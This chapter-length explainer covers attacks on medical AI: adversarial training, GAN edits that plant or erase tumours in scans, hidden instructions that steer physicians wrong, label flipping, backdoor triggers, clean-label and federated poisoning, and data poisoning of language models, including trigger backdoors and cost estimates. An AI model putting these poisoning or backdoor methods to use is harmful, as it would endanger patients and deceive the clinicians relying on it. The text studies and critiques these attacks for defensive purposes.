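If models learn fragile patterns because training rewards them, a developer can change what training rewards. Adversarial training does this by attacking the model throughout its training and requiring correct answers on the attacked images. Madry and colleagues set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) as a min-max problem:

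min<sub>θ</sub> average over (x, y) of [ max<sub>‖δ‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most while moving no pixel by more than ε. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses weights θ that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, developers run PGD on each batch of training images to approximate the maximum, then adjust the weights on the altered images in the usual way. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst altered image gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss.

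New adversarial examples have to be generated throughout training, because the model changes after every step. In preliminary tests for *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) retrained their model on batches of adversarial examples made in advance and saw no gain in robustness. Mouton and colleagues estimate that generating examples with ten PGD steps per batch makes training take about ten times as much computation.

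Mouton and colleagues used a variant called TRADES, which adds two terms. One is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The other is a penalty that grows as the model's answers on the clean and attacked versions move apart, and a setting chosen by the developer decides how much the penalty counts. The team then attacked all the models at ε = 4/255 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The models with standard training fell to 0% balanced accuracy, apart from one that still read a single breast image correctly. The adversarially trained models kept 57% to 74%:

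| Adversarially trained model | Balanced accuracy, clean images | Balanced accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| Chest X-ray | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| Retinal scan | 72.6% | 59.0% |
| CT organ slices | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% |

The protection lowered balanced accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on colon tissue, from 88.6% with standard training to 76.1% with the protection. On retinal scans, it fell from 82.9% to 72.6%.

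On colon tissue, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12.5 points on clean images and raises it by 57.5 points on attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of images are attacked. For retinal scans, the threshold is about 15%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and adversarial training could be worthwhile at a much lower rate if attackers targeted a few valuable cases. But a hospital would be giving up correct diagnoses now to guard against an attack that nobody has yet confirmed on a deployed clinical model. Finlayson and colleagues called this trade-off an ethical problem in 2018.

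Adversarial training may also help models handle faulty images. Mouton and colleagues tested the same models on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other artificial faults. The colon model scored 24.9% on these images with standard training and 45.8% with adversarial training. The retinal model scored 27.7% and 60.9%. Only the chest X-ray model did not benefit. Hospitals are much more likely to have a badly adjusted scanner than an attacker, so this could be the better argument for the method. The team acknowledges that ordinary training on blurred and noisy images, which it did not try, might close part of the gap with fewer resources.

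Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs by different amounts on different tasks. When Wiedeman and Wang added it to the training of groups of ECG models, accuracy on unaltered traces fell slightly for one-channel recordings with four possible answers and considerably for 12-channel recordings with nine. They also tried a quicker defence that discourages the models in a group from learning the same features. It added about 10 minutes to a training run of nearly six hours, and on the one-channel recordings it improved accuracy under strong attacks without harming ordinary performance.

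Balli and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy after training a model to resist attacks. The model judges the quality of CT scans so that hospitals can use the lowest adequate dose of radiation. It looks for a faint disc in scans of a plastic test object, rates its confidence that the disc is there, and marks the position. The team generated new FGSM attacks during training and gave clean and attacked images equal weight. They then tested the model with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces an error. Its success rate against the confidence rating was 7%, down from 52% before the training. The combined score for detecting and locating discs showed no statistically significant change and stayed close to that of human observers.

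The easy task may explain much of the difference from Mouton's results. A disc in a block of plastic is a simple shape on a plain background, so a model that has to ignore faint patterns loses little useful information. The nine types of colon tissue differ in fine texture, and adversarial training suppresses some of the information that helps tell them apart.

Balli and colleagues also tested the defence against only FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, whereas Mouton and colleagues used a much stronger combination of attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and normally succeeds almost every time against an undefended model, so its 52% success rate before retraining suggests that it was not working at full strength. The drop to 7% after retraining may therefore overstate the defence's effectiveness. Retraining stopped nearly every attack at budgets of 0.01 or less, but FGSM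 still succeeded on about 60% of attempts at the larger budget of ε = 0.1.

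## Altered scans and whether clinicians notice

The attacks in the previous section fool a model without visibly changing the image, so a radiologist who checks the X-ray can still see a collapsed lung that the software missed. An attacker with the same access could instead erase the disease from the image, or add a tumour that the patient doesn't have. The radiologist and the model would then probably reach the same wrong diagnosis.

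### How software fills in part of a scan

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) made such edits to CT scans of the lungs using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator fills in the blanked-out centre of a small block of the scan. The discriminator receives either the filled block or the original and estimates which it is. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to make them harder to distinguish, until the fillings look like real tissue that joins up with its surroundings.

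The training images determine what the generator puts in the gap. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on lung nodules (small round growths that can be cancer) at least 10 mm across, so it filled any gap with a large nodule. They trained another on harmless growths under 3 mm, and it filled gaps with nearly healthy lung. The training scans came from a free public collection, and each network took 26 hours to train on one graphics card. Without human help, the software finds a suitable spot, fills it, adds grain to match the scanner's and pastes the block back.

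A perturbation budget does not describe this kind of edit. The blanked-out centre is a cube 16 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side. If it kept that size in the full scan, it would cover 4,096 of about 157 million voxels, or one in 38,400. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, and solid tissue is very roughly 800 units denser than air-filled lung. Suppose an edit changes every voxel in the cube by 800 units, while faint noise changes every voxel in the scan by 1 unit:

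| | Largest change to any voxel | Average change over the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Edited cube | 800 units | 0.02 units |
| Faint noise | 1 unit | 1 unit |

A limit on the largest change to any pixel would rule out an edit that plants a nodule but allow adversarial noise, and a limit on the average change could do the reverse. Neither limit takes into account whether the change looks like a tumour. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because it trains a model to keep its answer when pixel values change only slightly, whereas a model that reports a planted nodule is correctly describing the altered scan.

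### Lung scans in 2019

Mirsky and colleagues recruited three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. They also tested the software that had won a $1 million competition in 2017 for diagnosing lung cancer. In the first trial, each radiologist read 80 complete scans without knowing that some were altered. The team had added nodules to 30 scans and removed every nodule from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, half with cancer and half without.

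| | Radiologists fooled | Software fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules added | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 scans |
| Nodules removed | 81 of 90 readings | 26 of 30 scans |

These counts come from the patient-by-patient results. The paper's text gives higher figures for removal, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. On the genuine scans, the radiologists found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and cleared the healthy patients every time, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Only one noticed anything odd, some noise near a removed nodule. The radiologists agreed that a third of the planted cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

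The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Planted nodules still fooled them 70% of the time and removed nodules 90%, according to the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives 60% and 87%. The warning helped mainly against planted nodules, probably because a suspicious radiologist can examine them, while a removal leaves only ordinary-looking lung. The radiologists also called many genuine findings fake and had little confidence in their judgements.

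Cruder forgeries were much easier to spot. When the software pasted in nodules cut from other patients' scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted nodules had mismatched grain and cut across airways.

Mirsky and colleagues tested only three radiologists, but argued that more would not have changed the result because the three agreed so closely (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Close agreement among three people can't show how other radiologists would do, but it does suggest that having a second radiologist read the same altered scan would offer little protection.

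With a hospital's permission, the team tested whether an attacker could reach the scans on its network. They went in at night, when the cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to connect a pocket-sized computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the network. They could control the device over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They then scanned a medical dummy and found that its images crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff.

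The supplier of the hospital's image archive, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encrypting this traffic "is not common practice". The test showed that an intruder could intercept scans in one hospital in 2019. This test was separate from the reading trials, so no radiologist diagnosed a patient from a scan altered on a live network.

### Mammograms in 2021

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a larger experiment on breast X-rays. They used images from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh to train a diagnostic model and two GAN generators, one to insert cancerous tissue and one to remove it. The model had correctly read 363 of the 438 test images, and the edits reversed its answer on 251 of those (69%). Removal worked on 42 of the 44 cancers the model had detected, and insertion worked on 209 of 319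 healthy images. The model had missed 30 of the 74 genuine cancers before any editing, and this low sensitivity probably made removal easier.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real, without having to make a diagnosis. They first looked at 100 real images to get used to the format, and at another 100 without knowing they were real. Next, they judged 436 images, half of them fake. The team then showed them 100 pairs of real and altered images, each with a third image showing the difference, and tested them again on 440 new images.

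| Experience | Fakes spotted before teaching | Fakes spotted after | Real images accepted before | Real images accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Teaching clearly helped two radiologists, but one of them also rejected more real images afterward. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting fakes. All of them viewed images shrunk to roughly half their original height and width, so the images lacked some of the detail that a clinic's screen would show.

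Zhou and colleagues suggest that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms in order to catch more attacks. Whether this is practical depends on how common attacks are. After training, the best-performing radiologist caught 70% of fakes and rejected 5% of real images. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, this radiologist would catch 70 of the 100 fakes in 100,000 mammograms but raise 4,995 false alarms, or about 71 for every fake caught. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one in 1,000. Radiologists who had that many false alarms would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

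Zhou and colleagues expect a wholly invented image to be easier to catch than a local edit, because it wouldn't match the patient's notes and earlier images.

People also miss most forgeries in medical paperwork, even when warned, though the task differs from reading scans. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails* (2026), participants knew that someone might have used AI to alter some of the doctors' notes they saw. They flagged 125 of 348 altered notes (36%), and their overall accuracy was 46%.

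Software might detect altered scans better than people do, and *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) compares detectors designed for this purpose. Methods developed for photographs can't be applied directly to scans. Many look for the noise pattern that a particular camera leaves in every picture, but a CT scanner computes its images from many X-ray measurements, which changes the noise. When Mirsky and colleagues tried one such method on their altered scans, it did not work without modification.

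### Misleading advice about genuine evidence

An attacker can also corrupt the advice clinicians receive without altering the evidence. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested this on 225 physicians from 42 countries in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint posted in October 2026. The physicians, who all had expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injury and similar emergencies), made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases from that field. Each of them used the same AI model under two sets of hidden instructions, one steering them towards options that an expert panel considered correct and the other towards options the panel considered harmful.

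| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

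The 47-point gap probably overstates the damage compared with having no AI, because the physicians in the comparison condition had a model guiding them towards the right answer. Without it, more than 2% of their decisions might have been harmful. An attacker would need to control the model's instructions. Yesil (2026) notes in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* that the trial does not show that everyday tools are malicious.

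Errors planted in advance did less harm in an earlier trial, which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and each worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the suggestions.

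*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case in which the patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never seen. The group given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, against 84.9% for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the 73.3% average includes people who may never have read the errors.

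The two trials measured different outcomes, so their numbers can't be compared directly. But unlike a fixed error, a model that pursues a goal through a conversation can respond to a doctor's doubts and return to the same target at the next decision.

A careful doctor can check deliberately misleading AI advice against the case information, but an altered scan corrupts part of that information. Barrit's physicians had genuine case information, so a colleague who read the same case without the AI might well have disagreed with them. A colleague who read an altered scan would see the same false tumour, so the doctor would need evidence from outside the image, such as an earlier scan, a repeat scan or a biopsy.

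### What a clinician in the loop can catch

Many plans for medical AI rely on a clinician to catch its mistakes. The American College of Physicians, for example, holds that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Whether a clinician's check works against an attack depends on which image the clinician sees.

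| What the attacker did | What the clinician sees | Can the clinician catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Added invisible noise | An image with the same visible anatomy | Yes, by reading the image independently |
| Edited only the copy sent to the AI | The untouched image | Yes, by reading the image independently |
| Edited the image before anyone read it | The same false anatomy as the AI | Rarely, without other evidence |
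| Corrupted the AI's advice | Genuine evidence and a persuasive argument | Sometimes |

In the first two rows, the clinician has the information needed to overrule the model. Zhou and colleagues expected experts to catch noise attacks easily, because the model's answer wouldn't match what they could see. Experiments with wrong AI advice suggest this was optimistic. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac describes, 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided.

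Showing the clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used helped little. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in an experiment with 257 medical students, in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right but worsened them when it was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so practice may not solve the problem either.

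A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer would be harder to sway, and any disagreement with the model would be on record. This takes time, which removes much of the benefit if the hospital bought the software to read scans faster.

When a clinician and a model both read the same altered scan, their agreement is misleading. In Mirsky's study, the radiologists and the lung-cancer software mostly gave the same wrong answers, so a hospital that compared the two would have found little to investigate. Fake disease added to a scan may be discovered later because it leads to further tests, though one of those tests may be an unnecessary operation. Real disease erased from a scan leads to no follow-up and may stay hidden until the patient has symptoms.

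Clinicians therefore help protect against some attacks, but they are not a sufficient safeguard. They are most effective when they independently read an unaltered image, which requires the hospital to secure the image itself.

### Signing images at the scanner

Mirsky and colleagues considered digital signatures the best way to detect altered scans. A signature improves on the plain hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed, because an intruder who can change both an image and its stored hash can compute a new hash to match. To sign an image, the scanner combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the altered image.

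DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. Some suppliers offered the feature in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any image archive that used it. They add that the radiologist's viewing software must check the signatures, and so must any AI product that receives the images. Encrypting the hospital's network would have stopped their hidden computer from reading the scans, but it would not protect files from an intruder inside the archive. Checking signatures can reveal changes made in either place, and it detects invisible noise as readily as a planted tumour.

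A signature proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. It can't reveal a patch on the camera lens, or malware on the scanner's workstation that edits the image before signing. It also doesn't help if an intruder steals the signing key, or infects the viewing software so that it displays a false image after the signature is checked. If the signature covers the pixels but not the patient's name and the date, an intruder could pass off one patient's genuine scan as another's.

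Another practical drawback of signatures is that legitimate changes also invalidate them. A hospital that compresses an image or removes the patient's name for research has to sign the new version, and whoever controls the key for the new signature can approve an altered scan. Older scanners and outside clinics may send unsigned images. If the hospital accepts those, an intruder can delete the signature from an altered scan and pass it off as a scan from one of these sources.

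## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning attacks a model through its training data. An attacker can mislabel X-rays or contribute misleading images to a training archive. A scanner's signature prevents neither, because it doesn't cover labels added later or control what contributors submit. The attacker may act months before the model is first used on a patient, and never needs to enter the hospital where the harm occurs.

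The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs, or both.

### Flipped labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of training images but not the images themselves. Someone with access to the labelling tool might relabel X-rays of collapsed lungs as "no finding", and training would then lower the model's collapsed-lung score for similar X-rays.

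How far the score falls depends on the share of labels the attacker flips. Suppose a group of diseased X-rays look alike to the model, so that it gives them all the same score p, and a share q of them carry the wrong label. The average loss over the group is

−(1 − q) ln p − q ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest when p = 1 − q. If the attacker flips 10% of the labels, the best score is 0.90, and a model with a threshold of 0.5 still flags every one of these X-rays. The attacker has to flip more than half before the model clears them. Random flips across a large archive are therefore inefficient. Flips concentrated on a rare condition cost much less: if only 40 X-rays in the archive show it, 21 flips are enough.

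Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, because they can memorise individual images. Zhao and colleagues note that a large network can absorb poisoned examples without getting much worse on ordinary ones. Researchers have also tried untargeted label flips on medical data, for instance flipping 10% of the labels in a breast-cancer dataset. The survey also lists FLIP, a method from Jha and colleagues that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels.

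### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually changes both images and labels. Write T(x) for an image x with the trigger added, perhaps a small white square in one corner, and t for the answer the attacker wants, say "no finding". The attacker puts the square on some diseased X-rays and labels them t. The developer, who knows nothing of this, trains on everything and so minimises

Σ<sub>clean</sub> L(θ, x, y) + Σ<sub>poisoned</sub> L(θ, T(x), t)

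The two sums barely conflict, because a network can keep both low if it classifies ordinary X-rays normally and outputs t whenever an image contains the square. Accuracy on an ordinary test set reflects only the first sum, so it can stay high.

The invented four-region model from the fast gradient sign example can illustrate this with a fifth input, s, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Its weight, v, starts at 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to v is s(p − y), where y is 1 for disease and 0 for health. Clean X-rays don't change v because s is 0. Each poisoned X-ray has the trigger and the label "healthy", so it lowers v by the step size times p. With a step size of 0.1 and the other weights held fixed, eight poisoned copies of the diseased X-ray from that example lower its total z from 0.4 to −0.04 when the trigger is present, and the model stops flagging it. Without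 the trigger, z is still 0.4, and accuracy on ordinary X-rays is unchanged.

Researchers report two numbers for a backdoor. *SoK* (2023), a review of triggers in image classification, defines the attack success rate on a test set in which every image carries the trigger. It defines the clean accuracy drop as the difference in accuracy between the poisoned model and a clean one on ordinary images. A hospital can't compute either number because it doesn't know the trigger and has no clean version of the product for comparison.

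The trigger can be tiny. *Explainability Matters* (2021) tested squares from one to four pixels on a side, the largest of which would cover 0.03% of an image 224 pixels on a side. It used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. In a collection of that size, 250 poisoned X-rays would make up 0.22%. The target was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network, which had to recognise 14 diseases. The researchers trained it on the poisoned collection four times from different random starting points and averaged the results, which reduces the risk that one lucky run makes a backdoor look more reliable than it is. They counted successes at two score thresholds, 0.6 and 0.9.

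Backdoors also work on models trained on patient records. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021), researchers planted backdoors in three types of model, using some triggers to cause false alarms and others to cause missed detections. The attacks succeeded more often when a larger share of the records was poisoned or the trigger was stronger. At the trigger strength used in their main tests, the researchers found it hard to see any difference between clean and poisoned records.

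### Poison with correct labels

A doctor who checks the labels would notice diseased X-rays marked "no finding". Clean-label poisoning avoids this check because every label is right.

One version targets a single future image. The attacker takes a healthy X-ray b, which correctly carries the label "healthy", and alters it slightly so that the network's inner layers respond to it almost as they respond to a chosen diseased X-ray g. With φ for the response of those layers and β for the weight placed on staying close to b, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

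‖φ(x) − φ(g)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

x still looks like a healthy chest to a person. A model trained to label x as healthy tends to label g as healthy too, because its inner layers represent the two similarly. Specialists call this a feature collision.

A clean-label backdoor puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. An attacker who wants triggered X-rays to be classified as "no finding" would add the trigger to healthy X-rays. This is difficult because the network can already recognise most healthy X-rays from the anatomy, so it tends not to learn the trigger. Attackers can favour images that the network has difficulty classifying, where the trigger is more useful as a clue. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) compares such choices with random selection for an attacker who supplies only part of the training data, as a single hospital in a research partnership would.

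*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), which is not specific to medicine, shows how little ordinary accuracy can reveal:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the clean model | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the poisoned model | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Attack success on triggered images | 93% | 91% | 90% |

The poisoned models lost one or two percentage points of accuracy. On a test of 1,000 images, the random choice of images shifts measured accuracy by nearly a point in either direction, so a hospital could easily miss such a loss even if it had a clean model for comparison.

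### Malicious updates in federated learning

Privacy law makes it hard for hospitals to pool patient records. Federated learning lets them train a shared model anyway. A central server sends the current weights to every hospital, each hospital trains on its own records, and each sends back only the change in the weights. The server averages the changes and starts another round. If hospital k has n<sub>k</sub> of the n records and sends the change Δ<sub>k</sub>, one round is

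θ ← θ + (n<sub>1</sub>/n)Δ<sub>1</sub> + (n<sub>2</sub>/n)Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + (n<sub>K</sub>/n)Δ<sub>K</sub>

In federated learning, a malicious hospital, or an intruder in an honest one, can poison the local records and train on them as usual, or write a malicious model update directly. Averaging offers some protection because each of 50 equally weighted hospitals contributes only a fiftieth of the result, but the attacker can multiply the update by 50 to compensate. If the server caps the size of each update, the attacker has to make a small change in every round instead.

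The server never sees the X-rays, so nobody running it can check them for white squares or wrong labels. Some systems also hide the individual model updates from the server. These measures protect patients' privacy but also make an attack harder to detect.

### Medical misinformation in language-model training data

Language models learn without labels, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web. Anyone who publishes a web page may be contributing to the training data, and an attacker can poison that data with false text alone.

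In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted AI-written medical misinformation into The Pile, a public training collection that includes medical literature. They produced 150,000 false articles in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

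Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a reposted press report, puts the share of wrong or harmful answers at over 10% when 0.01% of the training data was misinformation, and over 7% at 0.001%. The two reports leave the size of the effect uncertain because the 4.8% increase in harmful answers could be absolute or relative. If harmful answers rose by 4.8 percentage points to just over 7%, the poisoned data roughly tripled their frequency. If they rose by 4.8% of the original rate, nearly 7% of the clean model's answers were already harmful, and the poisoned data added only about a third of a percentage point.

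*Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* reports that the poisoned models passed standard tests of medical knowledge, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. NYU Langone, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, also says that popular benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. This is because an exam covers all of medicine, so few of its questions touch the poisoned topic, and because picking an answer from a list differs from writing advice in full sentences.

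Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports that neither adjusting the corrupted model after training nor giving it relevant documents to consult as it answers (retrieval) repaired the damage.

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the answers instead of the model. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Software compares the medical claims in an answer with the graph and flags any that the graph doesn't support. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful content caught, with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

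F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the 91.9% is the recall in the same test, precision is about 80%, so one flag in five was a false alarm. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in daily use, because most answers are harmless. If half of the test material was harmful, the check must have flagged about 23% of the harmless half. At that rate, among 100 answers of which 7 are harmful, it would catch 6 and wrongly flag about 21. A graph also goes out of date, so the check would treat a correct statement about a new treatment as an error until somebody added the treatment to the graph. The check is still valuable because it works without information about how, when or by whom the model was poisoned.

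An attacker with access to the finished model can alter it directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false biomedical facts. They confirmed the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Clinical researchers often download shared models, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, so a corrupted copy could reach many users. Giving malicious text to an uncorrupted model during use is a different attack.

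### Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters

The team measured the poisoned articles in its vaccine test as a share of the training data, and used that share to estimate costs for larger models. According to Kowatek, they calculated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The share is still 0.001%, because both the training data and the number of articles are twenty times those in the vaccine test, which used 2,000 articles.

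Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a different attack did not need more poisoned documents as the training data grew. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, and the rest received half or twice that. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

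The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was visibly degraded when perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model (at 20 tokens per parameter) and 0.00016% for the largest.

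Further tests gave similar results. The team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples the attack needed.

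In this last experiment, the team added one harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, and trained the model to refuse it. Only the number of unrelated, harmless instructions grew a hundredfold. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant clean data doesn't weaken the attack. The team didn't test whether more relevant clean data, such as these refusals, would weaken it if the number of poisoned examples stayed constant.

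Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed the backdoors that Souly and colleagues had planted during initial training. They caution that this later training was simpler than what developers use, and that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had seen backdoors persist in larger models.

### Where "100 to 500 samples" comes from

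Farhad Abtahi and three co-authors soon used this result in a claim about hospitals. Their January 2026 paper, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argues that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, typically with success rates of 60% or more, and that the absolute number of samples matters rather than the proportion. The abstract of their November 2025 preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), includes the phrase "regardless of dataset size".

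The evidence is a table of six kinds of AI system, based on five papers: Wan and colleagues (2023) on instruction tuning, Rando and Tramèr (2023) on human feedback, Gu and colleagues (2019) and Liu and colleagues (2018) on backdoors in neural networks, and Rathbun and colleagues (2024) on agents that learn from rewards.

| System | Poisoned samples | Cited paper | Test data, as the table describes it |
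|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.6–13 billion parameters | 250–500 | Wan | Standard language datasets |
| Instruction-tuned language model | 100–250 | Rando and Tramèr | Synthetic feedback |
| Convolutional network for images | 100–500 | Gu | General image benchmarks, "some medical imaging datasets" |
| Vision transformer | 200–400 | Liu | Vision benchmarks |
| Federated language model | 250 | Wan | Simulated federation |
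| Reward-learning agent | 150–300 | Rathbun | Simulated environments |

Only the third row mentions medical data, without naming the datasets. The "application domain" column lists possible clinical uses of such models, such as diagnosis and radiology, but most of the attacks took place in other settings. Souly and colleagues used general web text and harmful requests in their experiments, with no medical task.

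Some rows also don't match their sources well. The model sizes and sample numbers in the first row match those of Souly's team, which the row doesn't cite. Souly's team reports that Wan's team attacked a model called T5 with as few as 100 samples. The fourth row credits results on vision transformers to a 2018 paper, published about two years before researchers introduced that design. A footnote points to ten more references in a supplement without linking them to rows, so those references may support the figures. As printed, the table can't establish a range for medical models.

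Other experiments give reasons to doubt that one number applies to every attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that success varied widely with the network, the trigger and the training method. Souly's team found that an attack that succeeded with 250 documents failed with 100.

Abtahi and colleagues attribute the independence from dataset size to repetition, but repetition does not change the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. Developers typically pass over the training data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, which Abtahi and colleagues consider sufficient however much clean data is present. The clean samples are repeated just as often, so in a million-image archive with 250 poisoned images, the ratio is about 1 to 4,000 after either one pass or five. Souly's fine-tuning runs made only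 a single pass, and the number of poisoned samples still mattered.

A better explanation may come from the model with the fifth input. Clean X-rays never contain the trigger, so only the poisoned samples change the weight v, whether there are a thousand clean X-rays or a million. Extra passes help the attacker because each one moves v further, but the attack is independent of the amount of clean data because the trigger is absent from that data. A deep network has no separate weight for a trigger, so clean training disturbs the backdoor a little, which fits the slow weakening that Souly's team observed.

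This explanation also predicts that the claim should fail, and dataset size should matter, when the trigger is already common in the clean data. In one scenario from the January paper, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to a million-image archive so that a model misses pneumonia in a particular demographic group. Suppose the trigger is membership of that group, 10% of the images come from the group, and 5% of those show pneumonia. The archive then has 5,000 correct pneumonia labels for the group, and 250 false ones make up 4.8% of the total. By the label-flipping formula, the best score for these patients is 0.95, so the model would still catch their pneumonia. In an archive of 10,000 images with the same proportions, there would be 250 false labels and 50 correct ones, and the score would fall to 0.17.

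So both sides of the dispute can be right about different attacks. The number of poisoned samples should matter most for a rare artificial trigger, such as a white square or an odd phrase. Their share of the relevant examples should matter more for a false belief about vaccines or a bias against a common group of patients. An experiment could settle this for medical images by holding the number of poisoned images constant, varying the number of clean ones, and comparing artificial triggers with natural ones, but nobody has run it yet.

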